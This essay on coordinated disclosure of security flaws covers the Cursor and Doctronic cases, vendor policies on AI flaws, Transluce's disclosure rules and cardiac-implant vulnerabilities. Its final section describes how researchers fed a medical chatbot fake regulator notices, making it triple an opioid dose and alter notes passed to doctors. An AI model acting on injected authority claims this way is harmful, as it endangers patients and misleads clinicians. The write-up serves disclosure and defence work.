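The best-documented refusal to patch in 2026 concerns the coding tool Cursor. On Windows, opening a project folder in Cursor could automatically run a malicious program planted there. Mindgard gives these dates, except for the last two.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2025 | Mindgard finds and reports the flaw |
| January 15, 2026 | Cursor's security chief replies and invites Mindgard to a private bounty programme on the platform HackerOne |
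| January 16 | The programme rejects the report as out of scope, but HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens it |
| February to April | Mindgard asks for updates and learns nothing about a fix |
| June 1 | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| July 14 | Mindgard publishes the details, 211 days after its first report |
| July 17 | The flaw receives a public CVE entry with a high severity rating |
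| August | Cursor announces a fix |

The severity rating comes from *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), an entry on the site of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Cursor argued in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) that customers decide which folders to open, that the flaw affected only Windows, and that an optional setting already blocked it. It apologised only for being slow to answer. In August it updated the post to say that the planted file no longer runs.

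The flaw did not involve the model, and fixing it required no new technique. Because the report was "out of scope", Cursor would not pay for it, and for seven months it seemed that nobody would fix the problem either.

It is less clear whether publication produced the fix. A customer's post on Cursor's forum, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* (2026), cites press reports in which a Cursor spokesperson said the company had addressed the flaw on July 13. That was a day before publication and six weeks after Mindgard announced its plans. If the date is right, the threat to publish may have been enough to prompt the fix. The customer also complained that Cursor had not said which version contained the fix, so companies could not confirm that they were safe.

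Mindgard made polite requests for months without setting a publication date, and achieved very little. If it had said in December that it would publish after 90 days, users might have had the fix by spring.

### What vendors say they will accept

Cursor's refusal fits a wider pattern that Piao and colleagues documented. They took 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for disclosure policies on the companies' websites, bounty platforms and the rest of the web. They found 168 documents, some of which gave only an email address, and recorded which AI flaws each one accepted or excluded.

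The study sorted the vendors into three groups. Forty-six gave researchers some guidance on reporting AI flaws, 115 had a reporting channel but did not address AI flaws, and 103 either had no channel or refused AI reports. A vendor whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor's policy did not mention them at the time of the study, but the company had already patched a prompt injection.

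Vendors were most consistent about flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. Nine policies accepted reports about using a model's answers to copy it, and one excluded them. Ten accepted reports of harmful output, and twelve excluded them. One accepted reports of hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, and six excluded them. These counts are small and come from policies collected by August 2025, and at least one vendor called its exclusion temporary.

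In explaining their exclusions, eight vendors said they wanted evidence of real impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said reports could not be reproduced reliably, and four accepted the risk as low. Only two said they could not patch the flaw. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a fix is impossible, and a researcher deciding whether to wait should ask the vendor which reason applies. A clearer demonstration may satisfy a vendor that wants evidence of impact, but one that considers the behaviour intended is unlikely to change its mind without outside pressure.

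Behavioural flaws get the least attention from vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents in the study, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. Someone who finds that the triage assistant underrates the urgency of apologetic patients' cases may have nobody to report it to.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce's disclosure policy, published in August 2026, is one of the few that covers flaws without a patch. It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if it can be reproduced and passes three tests:

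1. The flaw is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
2. Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

For these flaws, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days if the system is publicly available. It waits longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort. Under that rule, Aim would have published in March 2025, before Microsoft's first attempt at a fix, unless Aim and Microsoft had agreed to an extension. Mindgard would have published in February 2026, five months earlier than it did.

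Everything else is a behavioural flaw, including flattery, manipulation, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in the time available, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Early publication makes sense if customers could choose a safer product and attackers would learn nothing useful.

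The third test makes sense, since there is little point in giving a developer time to fix a flaw that can't be fixed. But whether a flaw can be fixed is a separate question from whether attackers can use it, and combining the two in one definition produces odd results.

| Flaw | Can attackers use it? | Is a specific fix feasible? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text extracts patients' records | Yes | Yes, by restricting access | Security vulnerability |
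| Hidden text lowers a patient's rating | Yes | Only in part | Unclear |
| One jailbreak defeats most safeguards of a hosted model | Yes | Developers can block known versions | Security vulnerability, though the third test is doubtful |
| The same jailbreak works on an open-weight model | Yes | Not for existing copies | Behavioural flaw on a strict reading |
| The assistant underrates apologetic patients | No | Perhaps, by retraining | Behavioural flaw |

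The hidden line in the referral letter can fall into either category, depending on what it makes the assistant do. The jailbreak changes category when it is used on a downloadable model instead of a hosted one, even though it is more dangerous there. Transluce itself lists such universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, so it probably doesn't apply the third test strictly. It may count blocking one known jailbreak as a fix, even if a reworded version would still work.

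The exceptions solve much of this problem. They let Transluce withhold information that would mainly help malicious people, and Transluce specifically mentions open-weight models and other systems where nobody can feasibly patch the flaw. So it would not have to publish the dangerous jailbreak just because the flaw failed the third test. It can also keep some attack inputs secret to check later whether the developer has fixed the general problem or only blocked the examples it received. Researchers who report prompt injections could usefully keep some inputs secret too.

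The policy also lets Transluce tell other developers, and the platforms that host their systems, about a security vulnerability if it reasonably believes the vulnerability works on those systems too. Because this is optional, Transluce can limit how many people learn of the flaw, but it can also tell only one company when others are affected.

Judging behavioural flaws case by case is sensible, but it guarantees neither notice for the developer nor a disclosure date for the public. The bias against apologetic patients shows why a date matters. The developer may well be able to fix it, so advance notice could be useful, but patients face the same danger every day until it is fixed. A researcher borrowing the policy should add a time limit for behavioural flaws that is no longer than the one for security vulnerabilities, because behavioural flaws do harm even if no attacker finds them.

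### Safe harbour and non-disclosure terms

A researcher who thinks publishing is right may still fear legal action. Some vendors offer safe harbour, a promise not to take such action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the vendor's rules. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the others. Of all 264 vendors, including those with no policy, about one in five offered it.

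The promise binds only the vendor that makes it, not a prosecutor or another company whose model the researcher tested along the way. For the triage assistant, the researcher might need promises from the software company, the model developer and the hospital. The promise also usually depends on the researcher following the vendor's rules, which may include rules about publication. Cognition, for example, asks researchers not to disclose vulnerabilities publicly. If publishing without the vendor's permission voids the promise, the vendor can reject a report as expected behaviour and refuse permission, leaving the researcher to choose between silence and legal risk.

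A researcher who breaks a non-disclosure agreement may be in breach of contract even if the testing was lawful. Some agreements, such as Anthropic's terms for weapons-related reports, cover flaws the vendor has already fixed. Secrecy after a fix is easier to defend for a dangerous input that might work on other models than for the fact that a flaw existed. Paying a researcher for a report also doesn't guarantee that customers will hear about the flaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in AI agents but didn't publicise the flaws.

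Transluce may give no advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This protects Transluce's staff and gives developers a reason to behave better, but the developer's users may lose the protection of an early patch. An anonymous report, or one sent through CERT/CC, could often avoid retaliation and still give the developer a chance to fix the flaw.

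Another exception weakens the policy's 60-day limit. When a developer gives Transluce special access under a binding agreement, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy within that agreement. Evaluators with special access may find flaws that nobody outside could, so the public often depends on them most in these cases. They have the most bargaining power before they sign, when they can insist on the right to publish at least a general warning after a fixed period.

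An independent researcher should read the terms before testing the triage assistant and again before submitting the report. If the reporting form gives the vendor control over publication, emailing the vendor's security team instead may avoid that condition, though it may also mean giving up the bounty. The first email should state the publication date, since a vendor that considers the flaw intended behaviour has little reason to suggest one.

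## Patients' right to know and the harm that knowledge can do

Patients are not always better off knowing about a security flaw, although people who set a publication date assume that users are. Someone who learns that the device in their chest has a flaw may have it removed and die sooner than they would have otherwise.

In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), computer security researchers Kohno and Acar and philosopher Loh built a thought experiment around this conflict. The title refers to a puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

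### A device that nobody can fix

In their Scenario A, a company makes a wireless implant that extends patients' lives by ten years on average. No other device of its kind exists. The company built hundreds of thousands of implants ahead of demand and went bankrupt. About 85,000 people in the United States and many more elsewhere have one, and doctors are still implanting the leftover stock. Soon after the company closes, researchers find a flaw that could seriously harm patients if anyone exploited it.

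The other conditions remove almost everything that usually matters in a decision about disclosure.

| Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The maker is gone and nobody can update the software | Waiting for a patch |
| The researchers know that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if they publish it | Protecting patients from attack, or helping attackers |
| Researchers and the health industry have nothing to learn from the flaw | Making future devices safer |
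| News given to a large group, such as all doctors who treat the condition, will reach the public | Warning patients in confidence |
| The researchers must tell either nobody or everyone | Partial disclosure |
| Most patients would rather not have known, because of the distress | Assuming that patients will welcome the news |

If the researchers say nothing, patients keep the implant and its benefits without knowing about the flaw. Publishing lets patients decide for themselves. Some will then have the implant removed or refuse one, and others will keep it but live in fear, even though they know the chance of an attack is zero.

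Nobody could be certain of all this in a real case, and Kohno and colleagues say the scenario is deliberately unrealistic. It has no attackers, vendor or patch, so the arguments about deadlines and rediscovery don't apply, and the only remaining question is how the knowledge itself affects patients.

### Judging by consequences

Consequentialists judge an action by its results. Kohno and colleagues use utilitarianism, the version in which the right action produces the greatest overall well-being. They try several definitions of well-being because philosophers disagree about what it is.

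The argument for silence rests on three measures: health, happiness and how far people can live as they prefer. If the flaw is disclosed, patients who remove or refuse the implant will probably die sooner, and fear will harm the mental health of those who keep it. Both groups will become less happy, and those who die sooner will also lose whatever happiness the extra years would have brought. Most patients would also prefer not to know. On this argument, the researchers should not disclose the flaw, because every measure favours silence.

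Even if only 1% of the 85,000 American patients gave up the implant and each lost ten years of life, the total loss would be 8,500 years. Publication would not offset this loss by preventing attacks, because there would never be any.

This conclusion depends on judging one act at a time. Rule utilitarians instead look for the general rule that would have the best results if people followed it. Kohno and colleagues mention this approach but set it aside because they designed their scenarios to examine individual situations. It could well lead to the opposite answer. Suppose researchers and doctors had a rule of hiding flaws whenever they thought the news would do more harm than good. Patients would eventually hear of the rule and could then no longer take silence as a sign that their implants were sound, so some might refuse useful devices. A person who cares only about consequences could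 therefore support disclosure as a policy while admitting that it does harm in this case.

### Judging by duties and rights

Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it respects duties and rights. The paper's version comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that because people can reason about how to act, others must treat them as ends in themselves and never merely as means. In this approach, diverting the trolley is wrong because it violates one person's right not to be killed, however many people it saves.

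Patients have a right to informed consent and a right to make decisions about their own lives, which is why television advertisements for medicines carry warnings. A patient who doesn't know about the implant's flaw can't make an informed choice about keeping the implant or getting one, so silence violates both rights. By this argument, the researchers should disclose the flaw, and Kohno and colleagues add that this holds even if most patients would have preferred not to know.

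The argument is weakest where it assumes that patients have a right to know about a flaw that can never hurt anyone. Medicine advertisements warn about side effects that some people get. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know what could go wrong, but perhaps not about a defect that doesn't affect the result. The best reply is that patients should decide for themselves what is relevant, which is more convincing in real life, where they have good reason to doubt anyone who claims that the risk is zero.

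The paper also simplifies the duty-based approach by treating duties as absolute. Many philosophers hold that a more important duty can override a lesser one. On that view, the duty not to cause patients' deaths might override the duty to inform them, and both approaches could support silence.

Kohno and colleagues endorse neither approach. They say both have significant limitations and that ethicists often combine them. They also warn researchers not to choose an outcome first and then look for a theory that supports it. In a shorter article for USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, they report that people they asked informally were split on what they would do.

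### The Belmont and Menlo principles

Doctors and scientists faced this conflict long before security researchers did. In 1979 a US national commission published the Belmont Report, a set of principles for research on people (reproduced in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*). One principle, respect for persons, means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who can't. Another, beneficence, is an obligation to do no harm and to make the benefits as large and the harms as small as possible. Respect for persons corresponds roughly to judging by rights, and beneficence to judging by consequences.

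But the Belmont Report is less strict about disclosure than the duty-based analysis of Scenario A. It treats withholding information as disrespectful only "when there are no compelling reasons to do so". Preventing people from giving up ten years of life for nothing could be a compelling reason.

The commission also set conditions for studies that don't tell participants everything. The secrecy must be necessary for the study, any undisclosed risk must be no more than minimal, and there must be a suitable plan for telling participants afterwards. Silence about the implant meets the condition on risk, because the risk is zero, but not the last condition, because the researchers would never tell anyone. The commission held that researchers must never withhold risks to get people to cooperate, and staying silent so that patients keep an implant is uncomfortably close to that.

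These rules protect people who take part in research, and the implant patients never joined a study. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapted the principles to computing and extended them to people who are affected by research but aren't its subjects. That clearly includes patients whose implant somebody else has tested. Because researchers often can't reach everyone affected, the report suggests notifying service providers or others who can reduce the harm. For an implant, that would normally mean hospitals and doctors.

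Neither report ranks respect for persons against beneficence. In its ethics guidelines for a 2025 security conference, USENIX asks researchers whose principles conflict to explain how and why they made their decision. The explanation makes the decision easier to criticise, but researchers still have to choose which principle takes priority.

### Changing one condition at a time

Kohno and colleagues discuss the case where an attack becomes possible. Judging by consequences then requires estimating how likely an attack is with and without publication. They point out that a researcher might not know, for example, whether attackers already have the flaw or whether publicity would make them more comfortable using it. If publication leads to more attacks, the duty-based approach has to consider the rights of patients whom an attacker might harm as well as the right to know.

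An example with invented numbers, not the paper's, shows how this could work. Suppose each of the 85,000 patients has a 0.1% chance of dying in an attack if the researchers stay silent and a 0.5% chance if they publish. Publishing would then cause 340 more deaths on average, not counting anyone who gives up the implant.

Few patients could use the warning to live longer, because removing the implant would itself certainly shorten their lives. Suppose a patient would live another ten years without the implant and 20 with it. Even if a fatal attack would come immediately, removal would increase the patient's life expectancy only if the chance of an attack were above 50%. The real risk is probably far lower. *Patient informed consent, ethical and legal considerations* says that nobody had yet publicly reported an attack on a patient through a heart implant, although it considers the chance to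 be increasing.

The possibility of attack gives patients a stronger claim to know, because the risk is real, but telling them also increases that risk. The duty-based approach no longer gives a clear answer, since rights now support both disclosing the vulnerability and withholding it.

If a patch becomes possible, most of the dilemma goes away, because patients can learn of the flaw and the remedy together. They have much less reason to be afraid and no reason to remove the implant. Kohno and colleagues mention code escrow, in which someone else holds a copy of the software so that it can be repaired even if the maker has closed.

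They also describe scenarios in which the product's maker still exists. In the simplest, a patch takes six months. Attackers need three months to build an attack if the researchers publish the flaw, but a year if the researchers keep it private. Telling the company first means the patch is ready six months before an attack, while publishing first leaves users exposed for three months. Under both approaches, the researchers should tell the company first.

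In a variation, the company would sue to stop publication and wouldn't start on a patch until the vulnerability was public. Reporting it privately would then leave users exposed for six months, from the first attacks at the end of the year until the patch, while publishing would leave them exposed for three. The possibility of a patch therefore settles whether to publish or wait only if somebody will make the patch.

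**Doctors can tell patients about a vulnerability without making it public.** Kohno and colleagues suggest that health professionals could help word a public message so that it causes less alarm. They don't analyse a case in which the news stays private, so what follows goes beyond their paper.

A doctor can explain that the chance of attack is zero, answer questions and argue against removal. Patients also wouldn't first learn about the vulnerability from the news, and in the version for USENIX, exaggerated media reports are part of what frightens them. A private conversation would reduce the harm, but it would still inform patients who would rather not have known.

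Doctors could avoid that by asking each patient in advance, ideally before the implant goes in, whether they want to hear about flaws that require no action. A doctor who asks after a flaw is discovered reveals that there is one. If the patient has already answered, the doctor no longer faces a dilemma and can follow the patient's choice.

The secret would be hard to keep. If each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking it, as assumed earlier for embargoes, telling 200 clinics gives a 98% chance that the news gets out. Doctors would have perhaps a few days to call patients before the news breaks.

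**The wireless connection can be switched off safely.** This variation isn't in the paper either. Suppose a doctor can disable the implant's wireless connection without affecting the treatment. A frightened patient can then get rid of the fear without losing any years of life. That removes the main argument for silence, and the duty-based approach already favoured disclosure, so there is no longer a dilemma.

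But patients can disable the connection safely only if they lose almost nothing by doing so. If disabling it shortened a patient's life by a year and 10% of the American patients chose to do it, they would lose 8,500 years of life in total, as many as if 1% gave up the implant altogether.

The hospital's triage assistant is much closer to these easier cases than to Scenario A, because the vendor and the hospital can both act on the flaw. Fear could still do harm if it leads a patient with chest pain to distrust the hospital's triage and stay at home. A notice to patients should therefore first tell them how to get help, then explain the flaw.

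### Objections to silence and to the researcher's role

Withholding the news is paternalistic, because it takes a decision away from patients for their own good. Nobody can ask 85,000 people whether they want to know without revealing that there is something to know, so the usual defence, that most of them would rather not, cannot be checked with them. Being ill does not make someone unable to decide. The Belmont Report requires researchers to give even people with a limited ability to choose as much choice as they can exercise.

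The objection to silence is strongest for new patients, because they agree to surgery after hearing an incomplete account, while existing patients merely keep an implant they already have. Silence also becomes harder to defend once a patient asks directly whether the device has any known flaws, since a doctor who knows about the flaw must then either reveal it or lie.

Patients also differ in what they want to know, so the majority's preference is a poor guide to any one patient's. *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery*, a review of interview studies and similar research, found that some patients wanted every detail about their treatment, while others preferred to be spared some of the technical information. The same person can want both. In *Designing for patient decision-making*, people with an irregular heartbeat asked for detailed data about what might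 go wrong, but also described worrying constantly about it. Even a picture of a heart worried some of them.

A notice can partly allow for this by briefly stating what to do and offering details on request. That doesn't help someone who wants to hear nothing. But in focus groups for *Patient perspectives on the need for implanted device information*, patients with implants wanted a clear plan for telling them about device problems, which is some evidence against assuming that most would choose not to be told.

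A security researcher is also badly placed to judge how much harm the alarm would do. The harm can be serious. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* describes a Canadian study of 533 people who had their implanted defibrillators replaced after safety warnings. About 31 of them (5.8%) had major complications and two died, and replacement caused more complications than malfunctioning devices did. These warnings were not about security, and the figures don't measure how many people would ask for a replacement after hearing of a software flaw.

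The evidence on distress is also hard to apply. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports that 22.6% of people with implanted defibrillators have anxiety and 12.4% have post-traumatic stress disorder, so news of a vulnerability would reach many people who are already struggling. A two-year study, *Device-related events do not alter long-term psychological distress after implantable cardioverter-defibrillator implantation*, gives some reason to hope that alarm fades, but living through a problem with a device is different from hearing that a stranger could attack it.

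Researchers without medical knowledge can't judge whether the alarm would be deadly or harmless. That is a reason to ask someone who has the knowledge, not a reason to publish or stay silent. Scenario A rules out asking by allowing only two choices, but even there the news leaks only if the researchers tell a sufficiently large group, and two or three heart specialists are not a large group. Kohno and colleagues accept that real researchers could consult others or leave the decision to a regulator. *The Menlo Report* judges researchers by what a reasonable colleague would do, and one with no medical training would ask a doctor.

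The last objection is that the patients never chose the researcher to decide for them. When someone must decide for a person who can't, the Belmont Report calls for whoever is most likely to understand that person's situation and act in their interest. A stranger who hopes to publish a paper about the flaw is a poor fit for that role. But publishing doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher would still be deciding for other people, including those who would rather not know and those whom an attacker might reach.

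The researcher can at least share the decision. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) recommends starting with a list of everyone the research might harm or benefit. Kohno and colleagues suggest letting representatives of the affected people lead the decision in another of their scenarios, which involves stolen job applications. For the implant, a small group could include a patients' organisation, a heart specialist and a regulator.

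A group that small is also much less likely to leak the news than 200 clinics. The representatives may not share every patient's views, but they know more about living with an implant than the researcher does. They could put off an unpleasant decision for months, as a vendor can, so the researcher should agree with them at the start on a deadline for deciding.

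## Flaws in medical devices and AI health services in practice

Researchers who find flaws in real heart devices have to deal with the maker, the regulator and attackers, all of which Scenario A leaves out. In 2008 one team published its findings with the dangerous details removed. In 2016 two companies published without telling the maker, after one of them had bet that the maker's share price would fall.

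### The 2008 defibrillator study

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat and gives an electric shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors read and adjust it by radio. Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, examined a Medtronic model that went on sale in the United States in 2003. Kohno, who later helped write Scenario A, and the cardiologist William Maisel were among the team's leaders.

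The team used a software-controlled radio to read a fictional patient's name and diagnosis from the defibrillator, switch off its treatments and make it deliver a shock. Such a shock could cause a potentially lethal heart rhythm, according to *Researchers Hack Defibrillators* (2008), a university press release. The team could also keep the device's radio busy, which might drain its battery. They did this on a laboratory bench from a few centimetres away and did not try to increase the range.

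The paper named the model but left out details that would have let a reader copy the attacks. The team also broke with their field's custom by not describing a scenario in which someone attacks a patient, because health is such a personal subject.

In Maggie Fox's Reuters report *Heart defibrillator implants can be hacked*, Maisel said the team had contacted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, because the problem might affect the whole industry. The report doesn't mention whether the team warned Medtronic first. A Medtronic spokesman called the risk to patients very low and said the company would consider it when designing new products.

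The team had no patch to offer people who already had the device. It had built three prototype defences, including one that sounds an alarm when someone tries to change the settings, but these were for future models. Maisel said patients should not worry, and the press release urged them not to refuse a device their doctor recommended. This advice was reasonable because an attacker had to get within centimetres of the patient and work out the missing details alone.

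The news was more useful to the regulator. Congress's auditors, the GAO, reported in *FDA Should Expand Its Consideration of Information Security* (2012) that the FDA had considered accidental interference, but not deliberate attacks, when it reviewed this defibrillator and an insulin pump in 2001 and 2006. The FDA told the auditors that until recently it had not thought such attacks realistic. It issued final guidance on designing secure devices in October 2014, more than six years after the defibrillator study.

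### St. Jude, MedSec and Muddy Waters

In August 2016 the security company MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters announced, without first telling St. Jude Medical, that attackers could take control of the company's heart devices. Muddy Waters had sold St. Jude's shares short, so it stood to profit if the price fell. St. Jude was about to sell itself to another device maker, Abbott, for $25 billion. HIPAA Journal reports that St. Jude's shares fell 8% before closing 5% down, and that Muddy Waters predicted St. Jude could lose half its revenue for at least two years.

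According to Fortune (2017), the two main attacks would make a device pace the heart at a dangerous rate or drain its battery. MedSec made a more serious claim about Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that sends data from the implant to the patient's doctor. It said someone could use a converted transmitter to switch off treatment or give shocks from a distance.

The cryptographer Matthew Green helped check this claim and describes the test in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. In under three hours, his team opened a transmitter, installed MedSec's software and sent commands to a defibrillator from several feet away. Used transmitters cost less than $30 online. The implant was supposed to accept only commands with a correctly calculated code, but it also accepted commands with one fixed code that anyone could find in St. Jude's software. Many other makers' implants accepted commands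 from further away only after someone held a wand close to the patient's chest.

St. Jude sued both companies for defamation, calling their accusations false. Green and his colleagues worked for Bishop Fox, a security firm hired by Muddy Waters' lawyers, so their confirmation came from one side of the dispute. But the US government also confirmed a flaw in the transmitter in January 2017. The lawsuit probably also made more technical detail public, because the defence produced a long expert report that anyone could read.

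| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2, 2014 | Assessors whom St. Jude hired warn it about the fixed code |
| August 25, 2016 | MedSec and Muddy Waters publish their claims |
| January 9, 2017 | St. Jude, now part of Abbott, releases a patch for the transmitter, and the government publishes warnings |
| April 12, 2017 | The FDA sends Abbott a warning letter |
| August 2017 | Abbott recalls about 465,000 pacemakers for a software update |
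| April 2018 | The FDA approves an update for the defibrillators |

The first patch took 137 days. It dealt with what the FDA considered the greatest risks, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. Patches for the pacemakers took a year, and those for the defibrillators took almost 20 months. Some older defibrillators could not take the update. For these, the FDA offered the option of switching off the radio connection, according to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*.

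When the first patch came out, nobody had reported patient harm from these flaws, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). The FDA's warning letter to Abbott also concerned two deaths, but even Muddy Waters Research's *FDA Warning to Abbott on St. Jude Pacemakers and Defibrillators* links those to a battery fault, not hacking. Nobody seems to have counted the patients who were frightened by the news or who unplugged their transmitters.

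### Would St. Jude have stalled?

In *Medical device security*, a blogger who writes as august says MedSec had concluded that a device maker would act only if its share price was threatened. The best evidence for this is how St. Jude handled a 2014 warning from assessors it had paid. DOTmed's *FDA warns Abbott on heart device battery, cybersecurity issues* quotes the FDA's finding that St. Jude failed to include those assessors' results accurately in its risk assessments. A company that did this might well have ignored a report from researchers it had not hired.

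A case at Medtronic also supports MedSec. Researchers at the security company WhiteScope privately sent Medtronic a 22-page report on CareLink, a computer that doctors use to adjust heart implants. One of them said Medtronic took more than a year to address the problem, according to an article on the BreachExchange mailing list. In its first public notice, in February 2018, Medtronic said the findings "revealed no new potential safety risks", CyberScoop reports. That August the researchers showed a conference audience how an attacker could use CareLink to change a pacemaker's settings. In October the FDA approved a change that cut CareLink off from the vulnerable update network.

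MedSec had good reason to expect a delay, but this doesn't justify publishing without warning. The assessors in 2014 were not going to publish their findings, so St. Jude had no deadline. Nobody knows how the company would have responded to a report that gave it 90 days and went to the FDA at the same time. The CareLink researchers got their fix within about two months of putting public pressure on Medtronic, without surprising the company or betting against its shares.

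The model used earlier for the triage assistant allows a rough comparison of the harm from publishing and from waiting in this case. Suppose St. Jude would have taken 600 days to produce a patch after a private report, about as long as CareLink took, instead of the 137 days it took after publication. Suppose also that a warning protects no patients, since they can't repair an implant themselves. Publishing at once then does less harm than waiting only if attackers have more than about a 42% chance of finding the flaw during those 600 days. The true chance was probably much lower, because few people test heart implants and criminals can make money more easily elsewhere. However, the model exaggerates the harm from publishing here, since no attack is known to have followed.

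Muddy Waters also had a financial reason not to warn St. Jude. It had bet that St. Jude's shares would fall, and they might have fallen much less if the company had announced the flaw itself, together with a date for the patch. The fear that St. Jude would stall may have been sincere, but Muddy Waters would have had this financial reason even if St. Jude had been the most responsive company in the industry.

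### What is different about patients

Someone with a heart implant can't safely turn it off while waiting for a patch, as a website's owner can take a site offline. Even unplugging the bedside transmitter has drawbacks, because doctors use it to notice problems between visits and patients received the January 2017 patch through it. The FDA decided that the transmitter's benefits outweighed the security risk and told patients to keep it connected, but a researcher without medical knowledge might easily have advised them to unplug it.

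Adding security can also endanger patients. Green points out that a doctor in an unfamiliar emergency room may need to control an implant within moments, and nobody there will know the password. The GAO's experts warned that security features can also shorten battery life, and replacing an implant's battery usually requires surgery.

Installing the patch carries its own risk. The pacemaker update required a clinic visit. In its August 2017 notice, the FDA put the chance of an update completely disabling a pacemaker at 0.003%, or about 14 failures across 465,000 pacemakers. In practice the update seems to have gone well. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, and none of the pacemakers failed to pace.

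The same figure means three-quarters of those patients left their next visit with the old software. Project Zero's 30 days between patch and details would be far too short for an implant. The researcher should ask the maker how many patients have received the update, and keep the working attack private until nearly all patients have had a reasonable chance to get it.

Patients also depend on their doctors to explain the news. The FDA advises defibrillator makers that discover a fault to tell doctors before patients hear of it from the media, according to The Gray Sheet's *Dear Doctor*. The 2016 announcement reached patients through the media before their doctors had been told, so a cardiologist whose patient phoned that afternoon would have known no more than the television news had reported.

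### What the FDA and CISA do

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can act as a coordinator, but it doesn't regulate medical devices. Its *ICS Medical Advisory* on Merlin@home, which another part of the government first issued in January 2017, credits MedSec with finding the flaw and reports that St. Jude confirmed it and an outside security firm tested the fix. Such confirmation helps a researcher whose motives people doubt, because doctors don't have to rely on the researcher's word.

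The FDA regulates device makers, and its December 2016 guidance on devices already in use gives two time limits for a flaw that leaves patients at unacceptable risk. Within 30 days of learning about the flaw, the maker should tell its customers, suggest temporary protections and have a plan for a fix. Within 60 days, it should have tested the fix and begun to distribute it.

A maker that meets these limits can skip a formal report to the FDA if it knows of no related deaths or serious injuries and belongs to a group that shares information about security threats. Otherwise, it must file the report within ten working days of starting the correction. The limits do not create a legal duty to patch within 60 days. If a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the maker must report that within 30 days, or within five working days if it has to act urgently to protect the public.

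Since March 2023, US law has also required companies that apply to sell new connected devices to have a plan for coordinated disclosure. They must fix critical flaws as soon as possible, but the law doesn't set a specific deadline.

The FDA's 60-day limit for a fix is much shorter than the 180 days some disclosure guides suggest for embedded devices. A researcher who reports a dangerous flaw in an implant can reasonably ask the maker to notify customers by day 30 and fix the flaw by day 60, and send the FDA a copy of the request. St. Jude's first patch would have missed the 60-day limit by 77 days, although the FDA published the final guidance only after MedSec's announcement.

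The FDA's rules cover the hospital's triage assistant only if the agency considers it a medical device. Makers of AI health services sometimes answer to other authorities, as Doctronic does in Utah.

### Doctronic's prescription service

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew routine prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's approval, as MedCity News (2026) reports. The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York company that also offers a public medical chatbot. Mindgard, the security company that later published the Cursor flaw, tested that chatbot.

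Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) describes how researchers gave a chatbot fake announcements from regulators. The chatbot then told them that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. It also tripled its standard dose of the opioid OxyContin and classed methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. Mindgard's chief product officer, Aaron Portnoy, said the chatbot was among the easiest targets of his career.

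Most of these changes lasted only for one conversation, but SC Media reports that Mindgard could alter the clinical notes that Doctronic passes to a human doctor. A doctor in a hurry might approve a tripled dose because the notes list it as the patient's usual dose.

Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on January 23. Two days later it received an automatic message marking the problem as resolved. On January 27 Mindgard replied that the flaws were still there and that it intended to publish, and Doctronic's system closed the report again. Mindgard published its findings on March 4, 40 days after its first message.

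Doctronic answered that a doctor reviews its prescriptions everywhere outside the Utah programme, that the programme has strict checks, and that no Doctronic service can prescribe controlled drugs such as OxyContin. According to BestHub's *AI Doctor Can Be Hijacked to Alter Prescription Dosage*, the company also said that it had studied Mindgard's prompts and was improving its defences. Doctronic didn't name a particular fix in that statement, and Portnoy doubted that it had made one.

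The test shows that the chatbot accepted forged documents as genuine, but it is weaker evidence of danger to patients in Utah. Mindgard didn't test the version that renews prescriptions there, and its most alarming examples involved drugs that this version can't supply. The person who typed the false announcements would also have received the drugs. To harm somebody else, an attacker would need to get false text into another patient's conversation or notes. The test would have been more informative if Mindgard had tried to change the dose of a permitted drug, such as a blood pressure tablet, in the Utah system.

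Forty days was a reasonable wait for a hosted chatbot whose maker twice closed the report without dealing with it. But the messages in Mindgard's timeline all went to a support desk, which may not have had anyone able to judge them. The state would have been a better place to turn next, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) obliges Doctronic to keep its security up to date as new vulnerabilities appear, which gave the state grounds to demand an answer. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) argues that the FDA should set the rules instead, but a researcher can write to both without settling that dispute.

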